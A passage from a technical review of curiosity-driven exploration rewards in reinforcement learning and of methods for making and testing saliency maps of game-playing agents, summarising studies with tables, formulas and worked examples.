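| Agent | DoorKey, first | DoorKey, third | FourRooms, first | FourRooms, third |
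|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1,242,000 | 3,187,000 | 25,000 | 150,000 |
| Visit counts | 496,000 | 783,000 | 15,000 | 52,000 |
| Prediction error | 1,089,000 | 1,684,000 | 89,000 | 275,000 |
| Policy entropy | 595,000 | 3,301,000 | 2,479,000 | 6,875,000 |
| Skill discovery, before task training | never | never | 2,000 | 15,000 |

In DoorKey, the count-based and policy-entropy agents found the first reward at about the same time, given that the standard deviations were larger than the averages. By the third reward, the policy-entropy agent was far behind. The time to the first reward measures an agent's ability to find a reward, but not its separate ability to learn to return to it.

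Averages summarize these times poorly. The policy-entropy agent's average of 2.5 million frames in FourRooms has a standard deviation of 5.5 million, which would happen if four of the five runs were quick and one took about 12 million. Runs that never succeed are a bigger problem because the researcher has to choose a number for them, and Kayal and colleagues used 40 million. In a smaller DoorKey maze with image input, skill discovery averages 32.0 million frames. The standard deviation implies that four runs never found the reward and the fifth found it after about 18,000 frames, so the average doesn't resemble any of the runs. Reporting the median and the number of successful runs is clearer.

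Skill discovery shows that coverage alone can be misleading. With grid encodings it generally had the worst return of the four, yet in its second phase it had the highest position and observation coverage in three of the four environments. Kayal and colleagues attribute the poor return to the reward itself, which rewards the agent for going where a network can easily recognise its label, whether or not the place is new or useful. The heatmaps fit this explanation, since they show the agent concentrating on corners and other distinctive areas, though it could still pass through every square at some point in 40 million frames. Failure may also have raised its coverage, because an attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, but an agent that misses it keeps wandering until time runs out.

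The count-based agent had the most uniform heatmaps, though its visits were concentrated around the key in DoorKey. The policy-entropy agent sometimes stayed in one region even in the easy environments. These heatmaps come from separate runs of 10 million frames in mazes with a fixed layout, because averaging visits over thousands of different layouts would obscure the patterns. They illustrate the rewards' effects, but the return and coverage curves come from different agents.

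### Why counts did worse on images

With images, the count-based agent performed poorly in most environments. Policy entropy did slightly better in FourRooms and DoorKey, and every other reward solved only Empty. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of representing images. They reduced each image to a 16-bit code and counted the codes. There are only 65,536 such codes, and if two different scenes share one, seeing the first scene makes the second count as already visited.

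Poor counting can't be the whole explanation, though. In FourRooms with images, plain PPO and the agents with counts, prediction error and policy entropy all found the goal within about 8,000 frames on average, and for the third time within 42,000, a tenth of a percent of their training. Most of them still failed to learn the task, so the bottleneck came after they found the goal. Their policy entropy also stayed high throughout, which here probably indicates that the policy had not learned much, rather than persistent curiosity.

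Two other details weaken the comparison between input types. Kayal and colleagues reused the grid experiments' settings for images, including the weight on each bonus, and they used an 8 × 8 DoorKey maze for images but a 16 × 16 one for grid encodings. The results therefore show only that this count bonus, with these settings, lost its advantage on images.

The ranking also changes with the maze and the algorithm. Joseph and colleagues trained a DreamerV2 agent, which learns a world model, without any task reward and varied only the curiosity reward. In a MiniGrid maze with many rooms, their reward for information gain led to about ten times as many successes as a standard reward based on disagreement between models. In a maze with obstructed doors, APT, a reward for state entropy, led to about twice as many successes as the information-gain reward. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents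 in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared agents, children and adults in an open-world game and found that APT scored lower on state entropy than the other trained agents, even though state entropy is what APT rewards. Rewarding a quantity does not guarantee that the trained agent achieves it, so the quantity has to be measured.

### What novelty, information gain and empowerment look like

Kayal's environments contain no danger and nothing that moves at random, so they can't show how a reward changes an agent's response to either. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built a gridworld and trained agents in it with three rewards. The grid contains lava, which ends the attempt, and ice, on which the agent slips unpredictably. The agent starts in a corner and has to pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid.

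Novelty was the negative log of the fraction of past visits that went to the state. Information gain was how much a transition changed the agent's predictions. Empowerment was the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state. It is 1 bit if two actions lead with certainty to two different squares, and zero if both lead to the same random mixture of squares.

The first agents were tabular, meaning they kept a table with an entry for every position and direction. Over 10,000 steps, the agent with the information-gain reward discovered the most states, but it often died, because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip and sometimes slid into the lava. The empowerment agent stayed where it started and never died. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards, the agent explored most of the environment and avoided areas it had found uncontrollable, which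 gave it the best ratio of discoveries to deaths.

The second set of agents used DreamerV3 and had to learn their own states from pixels. The novelty reward used the same formula but counted the agent's internal codes, called latent states, rather than its positions. Mantiuk and colleagues found that these codes kept changing in a few dimensions as the world model trained, so familiar places went on producing novelty rewards, a failure the tabular agent could not have. For example, suppose the code for one corner accounts for 500 of 1,000 past visits, which earns a reward of −ln(0.5) = 0.69. If the encoder then gives that corner a new code, which accounts for 1 visit in 1,000, the reward is 6.9. The agent can therefore earn novelty rewards without moving. This agent had the lowest entropy of all the agents in both its observations and its actions.

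Information gain failed differently. In mazes where walls moved at random, the agent stayed and watched them, so its observations had high entropy but it rarely reached the goal. The cause is probably the way Mantiuk and colleagues adapted the reward. The tabular version measures how much the agent's model of the environment changes, and that change should shrink with experience. The DreamerV3 version measures the gap between the latent state predicted before an observation and the one inferred after it. If a wall moves to one of two places with equal probability, a perfect model predicts 50–50, the observation shows where the wall went, and the gap is 1 bit every time. The reward therefore behaves like the prediction error that traps an agent at a noisy TV.

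The empowerment agent's behavior depended most on its surroundings. In predictable mazes, it settled in open areas, as far as possible from walls and lava, where many paths stayed available. In mazes with random movement, it roamed continuously, apparently because standing still no longer preserved its options. Mantiuk and colleagues then tested the trained agents on new mazes with task reward. Novelty and information gain were better preparation for predictable mazes, and empowerment was better preparation for random ones.

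### An agent that sees more and learns less

The agent watching the moving walls had varied observations but little to show for them. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, isolate this difference in an example small enough to solve exactly. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes:

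1. If the agent chooses to inspect, the display reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Afterwards the display stays off.
2. If the agent chooses to play, the display stays active but reveals nothing about the alarm. Each reading combines a digit, which depends on the button the agent presses, with a colour, which is a fair coin flip. The agent knows this rule in advance.
3. In both modes, every second observation reports whether the alarm is ringing at that moment.

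We can simulate a playing agent's history from the inspecting agent's history by copying the alarm observations, pressing the buttons the playing agent would have pressed, and generating the digits and colours from the known rule. We can't do the reverse, because we can't tell from a silent playing history whether the alarm will ever ring. After a million silent steps, it may still ring at step two million. The same problem arises for a history of any fixed length, so a procedure that has to work in every case can do no better than guess, with an error of one half. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

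Viteri and colleagues turn this into a general definition. One policy explores at least as well as another if its history can eventually substitute for the other's in every possible version of the environment. By this definition, inspection is strictly better than play, but the usual measures rank play higher. Over 100 steps of pressing the same play button, the entropy of the readings is about 1.5 bits, while after inspection it is below 0.2 bits because nearly every reading is zero.

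Several curiosity rewards also favour play. For each, Viteri and colleagues worked out which policies earn the most.

The count bonus applies to the display and alarm readings, which can take four values. After inspection, at most two observations are nonzero, so the bonus totals at most about 20 over 100 steps. Pressing one play button earns about 30 because the observations are spread over more values. Over any span of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection.

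With a reward for surprise, the agent receives an average of 1 bit for each coin flip in play mode, however long it has watched. With a reward for empowerment, it receives 1 bit whenever the display is active and it can choose the next digit, and nothing when the display is off. In both cases, every optimal policy chooses play.

Even a reward for visitation entropy can fail to make an agent learn about its environment. In a separate three-state environment, one action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works and another leads to a random state. Every policy that maximises visitation entropy goes to the random state and stays there.

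### When a reward for information works

Rewards for information gain do better. Viteri and colleagues assign probability one half to the alarm never ringing, so inspecting provides 1 bit immediately. An agent that plays instead gets this information only gradually, as the alarm stays silent. An agent therefore inspects if it maximises information gain over any finite number of steps or if it discounts future rewards. But if it adds up information over infinite time without discounting, the two choices tie at 2 bits, because a playing agent would eventually hear any alarm that does ring, and the probability of a later ring shrinks towards zero.

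The tie arises because the alarm has infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always rewards better exploration if the sets of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite, and the agent starts by giving every world a nonzero probability. With infinitely many worlds, nonzero probabilities are not enough, and the proof needs further conditions on the set of worlds.

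How the reward measures a change of belief also affects what the agent chooses to learn. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, described by four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth. An agent rewarded for information gain chooses the first option, which provides 4 bits rather than 3. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the probabilities, learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 for each, or 3 in total. The agent then chooses the second option and never learns the fourth bit.

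These results are about optimal policies. Viteri and colleagues did not train any agents, and a training run differs from the alarm example in at least two ways. The agent may try inspection before it settles on play, so the training data can contain information that the final policy would not seek. Most training environments also restart, which gives the agent another chance to inspect, whereas the first choice in the alarm example is irreversible. The example proves that maximising a common curiosity reward can lead an agent away from information, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

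Measuring exploration by what an agent's history can reproduce is hard in larger environments, because the researcher has to specify every possible world. A practical substitute is to plant a few hidden facts, such as which of two switches opens a door, and test whether the agent's record of experience is enough to work them out.

### Which patterns point to one reward

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, designed environments so that different curiosity rewards would lead agents to different places. Each environment has 100 states, arranged as corridors and four rooms. The sink room has 50 extra one-way connections leading in, so it is easy to enter by accident. The source room has 50 leading out, which gives the agent many options. In the stochastic room, actions have random results, and the fourth room is neutral. They ran tabular agents for 10,000 steps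 in 50 of these environments.

| Reward | Where the agent spent its time | What else produced a similar pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Almost evenly across all states | A reward for states that are hard to reach from elsewhere, though more slowly |
| Surprise | Mostly the stochastic room, once it had learned the rest | A reward for surprise combined with random action |
| Information gain | Everywhere at first, then increasingly like a random agent | Random action, late in the run |
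| Empowerment | Familiar areas, usually the sink room | Random action, which also leads to the sink room |

Agents rewarded for surprise and agents rewarded for information gain become easier to tell apart over time. Both try unfamiliar actions early on, so a heatmap of the first thousand steps might not distinguish them. Once its model is accurate, the information-gain agent is no longer rewarded for staying in the stochastic room, while the surprise agent still is. The reward signals are even more alike than the early behaviour. Gruaz and colleagues computed both rewards along the path of a randomly acting agent and found a correlation of at least 0.87. Distinguishing such rewards therefore requires letting agents maximise them and watching long enough for their behaviour to diverge.

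Empowerment is easiest to recognise when the agent already knows the environment. When given an accurate model from the start, the empowerment agent moved to the source room, where it had the most options. When it had to learn the model, it avoided unfamiliar areas while still learning, because its untrained model represented the result of every action there as unpredictable.

Wide coverage, an early first reward and varied observations are much weaker evidence, because many rewards and other causes produce them. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), experts demonstrating a task covered more of the state space when researchers hid part of the information from them, even though the task was the same and there was no added curiosity reward. An agent that sees its surroundings poorly may explore widely for the same reason.

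Surprise, prediction error, the DreamerV3 version of information gain and counts of raw images can all make an agent stay near something random, so this behavior only narrows down the possible rewards. Changing the environment can narrow them further. If the walls stop moving at random and start following a fixed cycle, a prediction-error agent should leave once it has learned the cycle, and a count-based agent once it has seen every arrangement several times. If the cycle is long and complicated but has only three arrangements, the count-based agent should leave first.

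The most reliable way to interpret such a pattern is to train reference agents with each candidate reward in the same environment, using the same algorithm and several seeds. Under rewards called information gain, Mantiuk's DreamerV3 agent stayed with the random walls, while Gruaz's tabular agent moved on from the stochastic room. Using the behavior from one study to identify the reward in the other would have given the wrong answer.

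## Making attention maps and testing what they show

Two agents can take the same path through a maze while responding to different parts of the screen. To find the difference, researchers make attention maps, which most papers call saliency maps. Different methods can produce different maps for the same network and screen, and some produce maps that barely depend on what the network has learned. If a curious agent's map differs from a task agent's, researchers still need to test whether the agents respond to different parts of the screen.

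### Four ways to make a map

The simplest map uses the input gradient. Let S be the output of interest, such as the network's score for "left" before it converts scores into probabilities, and let x_p be the brightness of pixel p. The map is

m_p = |∂S/∂x_p|

A gradient saliency map measures how quickly the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. It is fast because one backward pass through the network covers every pixel, but it can miss the effect of larger changes. Suppose the score is the summed brightness of two ball pixels, capped at 1, and both have brightness 1. The sum is 2, so a small change to either pixel leaves the score at 1 and both gradients are zero, even though the score would drop to 0 if the ball disappeared. A variant called integrated gradients averages each pixel's gradient along a path from a black screen to the real one and multiplies it by the pixel's brightness,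 which gives each ball pixel 0.5 in this example.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured larger changes by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. The altered frame is

I′ = I·(1 − M) + A·M

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame I, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. With u for the list of action scores and V for the value estimate, each patch gets two numbers:

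S_π = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖² and S_V = ½(V(I) − V(I′))²

For example, if blurring the ball changes the scores for "up" and "down" from (2, 0) to (1, 1), the patch gets ½(1 + 1) = 1. Greydanus and colleagues did this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame, which takes 256 blurred copies.

The formula can mark a patch as important even when blurring it doesn't change the action probabilities. If a blur changes the scores from (2, 0) to (3, 1), the patch also gets 1, although the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Comparing probabilities avoids this, but then a patch has almost no visible effect when one action is already nearly certain. Greydanus and colleagues used scores because the maps were sharper.

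The size of the patch also affects the result. In the capped example, removing both ball pixels lowers the score by 1, but removing only one has no effect. Blurring a flat area of colour doesn't change it, so a large plain object may show up only at its edges. Replacing the patch with a grey square would remove more information, but it would also add edges that the network may respond to. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that patch size, replacement method and choice of output all affect tests of this kind.

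The method blurs only the latest frame, which causes a different problem when the agent has a memory. In Pong, the map for a strong agent highlighted the agent's own paddle and showed almost nothing at the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent was exploiting a predictable game. But the agent may have used its memory to work out the ball's position from earlier frames, which were not blurred.

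Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a grid of values for each of several features. If A^k_ij is the value of feature k at position (i, j), the map is

w_k = average over all positions of ∂S/∂A^k_ij

m_ij = max(0, Σ_k w_k A^k_ij)

The map is only as fine as that grid. A common Atari network reduces an 84 × 84 screen to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 12 × 12 pixels, far more than the ball in Pong. Averaging the gradients can also hide an object whose position matters. For example, an enemy on the right may raise the score for "left" while an enemy on the left lowers it. The two gradients may average to zero, leaving the map blank at the enemy even though the enemy's position decides the action.

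Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's value and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the basic rule as

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′j) R_j

where x_i is the activation of neuron i, w_ij is its connection to neuron j in the layer above, and R is relevance. The total stays the same from layer to layer. If a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 1 and −1, its output is 2 − 1 = 1, and its inputs get relevance 2 and −1. For networks built from common parts, this is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input, as *When Explanations Lie* (2019) points out.

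Many researchers prefer a variant called the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive weights and gives cleaner maps. Under this rule, the first input in the example gets all the relevance and the second gets none, even though the second halved the output. The z⁺ rule can also give different maps for networks that compute the same function. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) rewired an image classifier without changing its outputs, and nearly all the relevance moved to parts of the image that had no connection to the output being explained.

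### Networks with built-in attention

Instead of computing a map afterwards, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built one into the agent. Their network turns the screen into a 27 × 20 grid, with a key vector K_ij and a value vector V_ij at each position. A memory network produces a query vector q, and the attention weights and the result are

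A_ij = exp(q·K_ij) / Σ exp(q·K) and a = Σ A_ij V_ij

If there were only two positions, with q·K equal to 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The agent uses four queries at once, each producing one weighted sum, and it gets all its information about the current screen through these four sums.

Mott and colleagues tested whether the attention weights could be trusted. When they set every weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero, scores in four games stayed broadly the same, so the agent was not relying on the low-weight parts of the map. They also pasted an image of a fish into the submarine game Seaquest, in a place where fish never appeared during training. The agent turned to the fish and fired, then turned back and fired again because the image could not be killed.

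This is better evidence than a heatmap alone, though it is a single illustrated episode. The weights are also less precise than they look, because the values at each position come from layers that combine neighbouring pixels and earlier frames. A bright spot on the map therefore doesn't mean that the agent used only the pixels under it.

Curiosity modules can have attention layers too. In *Attention-Based Curiosity-Driven Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger and Szemenyei, 2019), one agent has separate attention layers for the actor and the critic, while others have attention inside the curiosity module. Attention weights in the module relate to predicting features or actions, not to the policy. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Santana, Costa and Colombini, 2023), attention selects which parts of a world model become active,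 so a plot of those weights would not be a map of the screen.

### Choosing which output to explain

Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions that mattered most to the actor in their Atari agents were generally very different from those that mattered most to the critic. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted the next alien to shoot, while the critic's still highlighted one the agent had just destroyed. Mott and colleagues found a similar split in an ordinary agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, where the policy map centred on the area around the player and the value map on the displayed score.

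If an agent has separate task and curiosity values, at least three maps can be made of one frame, including one for each value and one for their total. The total's map can hide what the other two show. Suppose blurring a door lowers the task value by 0.3 and raises the curiosity value by 0.3. The door scores ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 on each value's map but zero on the total's map, because the total value does not change. Since these scores use squared differences, adding the two separate maps does not generally produce the total's map. Signed gradients do add up, so it is worth keeping their signs until after the addition.

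If each map explains the action its agent prefers, two agents' action maps could differ only because one explains "left" and the other explains "jump". It is safer to explain the same action in both agents, or to measure the change in all the action probabilities.

### Turning maps into numbers

A heatmap is easy to interpret in whatever way we expected. To compare agents over many frames, we can divide each map by its total, so that the values sum to 1, and then calculate three quantities:

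- **Object share** is the sum over the pixels of an object, such as a door. A large object gets a large share by default, so this needs comparing with the fraction of the screen it covers.
- **Spread** is the entropy H of the map, the same formula as for visits to rooms. The effective number of patches is 2^H.
- **Change between checkpoints** is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If the shares of the player, the door and everything else go from 60%, 30% and 10% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the change is ½(20 + 0 + 20) = 20 points.

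The shared set of frames has to stay the same between checkpoints as well as between agents.

Spread is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose a screen is divided into a 4 × 4 grid of patches. The player, a key, a door and a skull occupy one patch each, and the other twelve are empty. The following numbers are invented.

| Network | Effect of blurring | Total effect | Effective number of patches | Share on the four objects |
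|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 at every patch | 0.16 | 16 | 25% |
| Task agent | 1 at the player and the key | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Curious agent | 0.5 at each of the four objects | 2 | 4 | 100% |

The untrained network has the broadest attention as measured by spread, although it has learned nothing about the game. Its object share is 25%, exactly the fraction of the screen that the objects cover, so its attention doesn't favor objects. Its total effect is also tiny, but that is weaker evidence because one network may produce larger scores than another.

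A little noise has a similar effect. If blurring each empty patch changes the curious agent's output by 0.05, a tenth of an object's effect, the effective number of patches rises from 4 to 8.8. Greydanus and colleagues saw unfocused maps early in training, so a curious agent that learns the task slowly might seem to have broad attention only because it has learned less so far. Including an untrained network of the same architecture makes this mistake easier to catch.

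### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when we remove that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

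Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed even when every layer was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training. In the gradient-times-input maps, a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, but the signed values no longer correlated with the original ones.

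LRP can have the same problem. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), a bird stayed recognisable in LRP maps after several blocks of layers were randomised. *When Explanations Lie* explains this mathematically. The z⁺ rule passes relevance down each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries, and the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another. The map at the bottom then has the same shape whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its brightness changes. This should matter less in game-playing networks with three or four layers than in deep image classifiers, but it still needs checking. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) traces both the clean look of such maps and their insensitivity to random weights to the removal of negative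 contributions.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's results depend on the images and the task. If an image has only one object on a plain background, a map may highlight it whether or not the network is trained. Guided backpropagation passed the check on images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Many Atari games have a few bright objects on a black screen, so a map that highlights them is not very informative by itself. A test with a distractor that looks like the important object is more useful.

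We can also test a map by training a network that must rely on a known part of the screen. Greydanus and colleagues put "hint pixels" at the top of Atari frames that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained networks to predict that move. Control networks got random hints. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the difference was clear in blur maps for all three games. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 48% thought the hint-dependent agent had the more robust strategy, and this fell to 26% when the videos included the maps.

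### Three versions of Pong

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, built a distractor into Pong and trained 50 agents on each of three versions of the game. None of the agents had a curiosity reward, but the design is a good model for experiments that use one. The first ball followed the normal rules in every version, with +1 for getting it past the opponent and −1 for missing it, while the second ball differed between versions.

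| Version | Second ball | Reward from the second ball |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | None | None |
| v1 | Bounces off both paddles | None |
| v2 | Bounces off the agent's paddle but passes through the opponent's | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it |

To measure relevance per object, Beylier and colleagues worked as follows:

1. They let an agent play ten games and sampled 150 inputs in which every object was visible and none overlapped.
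2. They used the z⁺ rule to divide the action scores among the neurons of the last hidden layer, and kept the smallest set of neurons that accounted for at least 90% of the relevance.
3. For each of these neurons k, they made a relevance map of the input x and averaged it over the pixels of object o with nonzero relevance. This gives R̄ᵏ(o, x).
4. They weighted each average by the neuron's own relevance R_k(x), added up the neurons, and averaged over the set of inputs X.

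The result is the "hierarchical attention" for each object:

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · R̄ᵏ(o, x)

A second metric, "combinatorial attention", records which objects a neuron responds to together. A set of objects counts if each has more than 25% of the relevance of the neuron's most relevant object, and objects outside the set have no relevance. The metric can distinguish a network with separate neurons for the ball and the paddle from one with a neuron that responds to both.

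The first ball got the most relevance in v0 and v1, but the second got slightly more in v2. To test whether relevance predicted behaviour, Beylier and colleagues set up 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents with more relevance on one ball tended to hit that ball. The v1 agents still had some relevance on the worthless ball and sometimes hit it.

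This is encouraging, but part of the agreement comes from comparing agents trained on different games. Training on v2 changes both relevance and behaviour, so the two would be correlated even if relevance did not help explain individual agents' behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if, among the 50 agents trained on v2, those with more relevance on the second ball hit it more often. The second ball also moves differently in v1 and v2, so the versions differ in more than reward. A curiosity experiment could keep the motion of both balls the same and change only the bonus.

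In all three versions, successful agents developed relevance on their own paddle late in training, at about the same time as their scores rose. The pattern was much the same in 20 new agents per version with the ball colours swapped, so colour did not explain the result.

Unexpectedly, the maps placed more relevance on the displayed scores for the v2 agents than for the other agents. In the most persuasive test, Beylier and colleagues followed this up by repeating the two-ball experiment with all 861 combinations of displayed scores for each of the 50 agents. The scores affected which ball an agent chose, but the effect differed between agents. One group mostly chose the first ball until its own displayed score approached 40, just before the end of the game, and then tended to choose the second. Another group's preference depended on whether the opponent's score was above or below 10.

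In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to four learning algorithms, four Atari games and a simulated human body with vision and a sense of its own position. They used a fixed set of frames throughout training and repeated their main results with gradient and blurring methods. The maps showed differences between algorithms and helped identify agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses.

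The 2025 follow-up also changed the metric from the average relevance of an object's pixels, used in the 2024 version, to their sum. This can reverse which object ranks higher. Suppose a paddle has 20 pixels with relevance 0.01 each and a ball has 2 pixels with relevance 0.05 each. The ball is five times as important by the average (0.05 against 0.01), but the paddle is twice as important by the sum (0.2 against 0.1). Comparing two agents on the same frames is less affected by this change than ranking objects within one agent, because each object is the same size for both agents.

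### Testing the story told about a map

Even an accurate map can lead to a wrong explanation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. For 40 of the claims, the papers offered an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only 3 of the 46 had further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps.

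Atrey and colleagues suggest writing a claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. We can then change the game and see whether the claim holds. They changed the game's state rather than the pixels, so that the game could have drawn the new screen itself. They tested three claims, using gradient, blurring and object-masking maps of agents trained with a standard actor-critic algorithm.

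The tests did not support the first claim, that agents playing Breakout learn to recognise tunnels and aim at them. Good agents often open a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball above them, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggested the claim. If it were true, the tunnel should remain salient when the whole wall of bricks moves sideways. Its saliency instead fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks, or the bricks, ball and paddle together, did not mirror the map either. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

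The map may have correctly shown that the agent was sensitive to those pixels in that position, and only the interpretation that it was "aiming at tunnels" was wrong. Concluding from salient doors that a curious agent is looking for unexplored rooms is the same kind of interpretation. Moving the door, or putting the same door in front of a familiar room, would test it.

The second claim came from Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The game is predictable, so the agent may have used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero now and then, changing it at random, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced or altered the rewards the agent collected, so the score did affect behaviour. But the score's saliency varied over time in nearly the same way under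 each change. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27, and was statistically significant for just one of the four. The map could show that the score mattered, but not how much a particular change to it would harm the agent's performance.

The third claim was that enemies become salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak and inconsistent across the five enemies. One enemy's correlation was −0.28, which on its own might have seemed to support the claim. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04. Consecutive frames also resemble each other, so 1,000 frames from one episode provide much less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated frames would.

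Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish explanations. Their experiments show that plausible explanations based on these maps can fail, including one that many people believed. The experiments used one kind of agent in two games, so they don't measure how often this happens.

### Where a curious agent points its camera

All of these methods start with a given image, but an agent that controls its own camera also decides which images its networks receive.

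In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated room, ten metres square, with one or two simply shaped objects. The agent could turn, move forwards and backwards, and push any object in view and within two metres. It had no task. A world model learned to predict either the agent's action from the images before and after it, or the next image's features from the current features and action. A second network, the "self-model", learned to predict how large the world model's errors would be after each possible action. The agent then favoured actions with large predicted errors.

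At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the world model's errors fell. Then the agent began to seek out objects, and the errors rose again because pushing an object is harder to predict than turning. With the action-predicting world model, the agent had an object in view and within reach in 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. In rooms with two objects, an agent whose self-model predicted errors 40 steps ahead went on to gather the objects together, while one that predicted only 5 steps ahead did not.

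The 61% figure combines looking with approaching, since a distant object in the middle of the image didn't count. When Haber and colleagues froze the world model's encoder at random weights, leaving its vision network untrained, the agent still had an object within reach in 48% of frames. A large change in where an agent looks is therefore poor evidence that it has learned to represent what it sees.

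Looking at objects seemed to help the encoder. The researchers trained simple linear models on each agent's features to recognise which of 16 shapes was in view. Accuracy was 28.5% with the curious agent's features and 12.3% with the random agent's, compared with about 6% for guessing. But agents that looked at objects more did not always learn better features. The agent that predicted future features had an object within reach in only 13% of frames, yet its error in detecting whether an object was present was 0.60%, compared with 0.92% for the agent that had one within reach in 61% of frames. Each training run used data from 16 simulated rooms, so averaging over the rooms does not show how much separately trained agents would vary.

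Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, studied looking separately from moving. Their agent stood at the centre of a room and could only turn, by up to 96 degrees at a time, or stay still. Each quarter of the room contained spheres with a different kind of behaviour, and the agent could see only one quarter at a time. Some spheres stayed still, some moved back and forth, and some moved at random. Others behaved more like animals; for example, one chased another, and one hid when the agent looked at it.

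The researchers compared several curiosity rewards. Their own, γ-Progress, pays for improvement in prediction:

r = (error of an older world model) − (error of the current one)

The older model is a slowly updated average of past versions. If its error in predicting a chasing sphere is 0.8 and the current model's is 0.5, the reward is 0.3. If both models have an error of 0.9 on random motion, the reward is zero, however long the agent watches. The main alternative measure, δ-Progress, compared the current model with the version from one update earlier, but the two were often too similar to produce a useful signal.

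Kim and colleagues measured gaze by dividing the time an animal-like sphere was in view by the time a randomly moving sphere was in view. They called a reward "indifferent" if its ratio was within two standard deviations of the ratio for random turning. A second room had three random spheres and one animal-like sphere. There, they called a reward "fixated on noise" if its ratio was more than two standard deviations below the ratio for random turning. They repeated both tests with eight animal-like behaviours.

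| Reward | Indifferent | Fixated on noise | World-model performance in the noisy room (random turning = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 13.8 |
| δ-Progress | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.5 |
| RND | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement between models | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.76 |
| Prediction error | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.59 |

Three of the five rewards left the agent with a worse world model than random turning did. A sphere that moves at random keeps reaching new positions, so it affects RND much as a screen of fresh static would.

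The size of γ-Progress's advantage is uncertain. Its average of 13.8 has a standard error of 5.3, and the performance plots show only the best five of ten seeds, which overstates the performance of methods that vary a lot between runs. The gaze ratio also leaves out time spent watching the other spheres. An agent with a ratio of 2 might watch the animal-like sphere 40% of the time and the random one 20%, or watch them 4% and 2% of the time while mostly watching a sphere that never moves. Reporting the time spent on each sphere would distinguish these cases.

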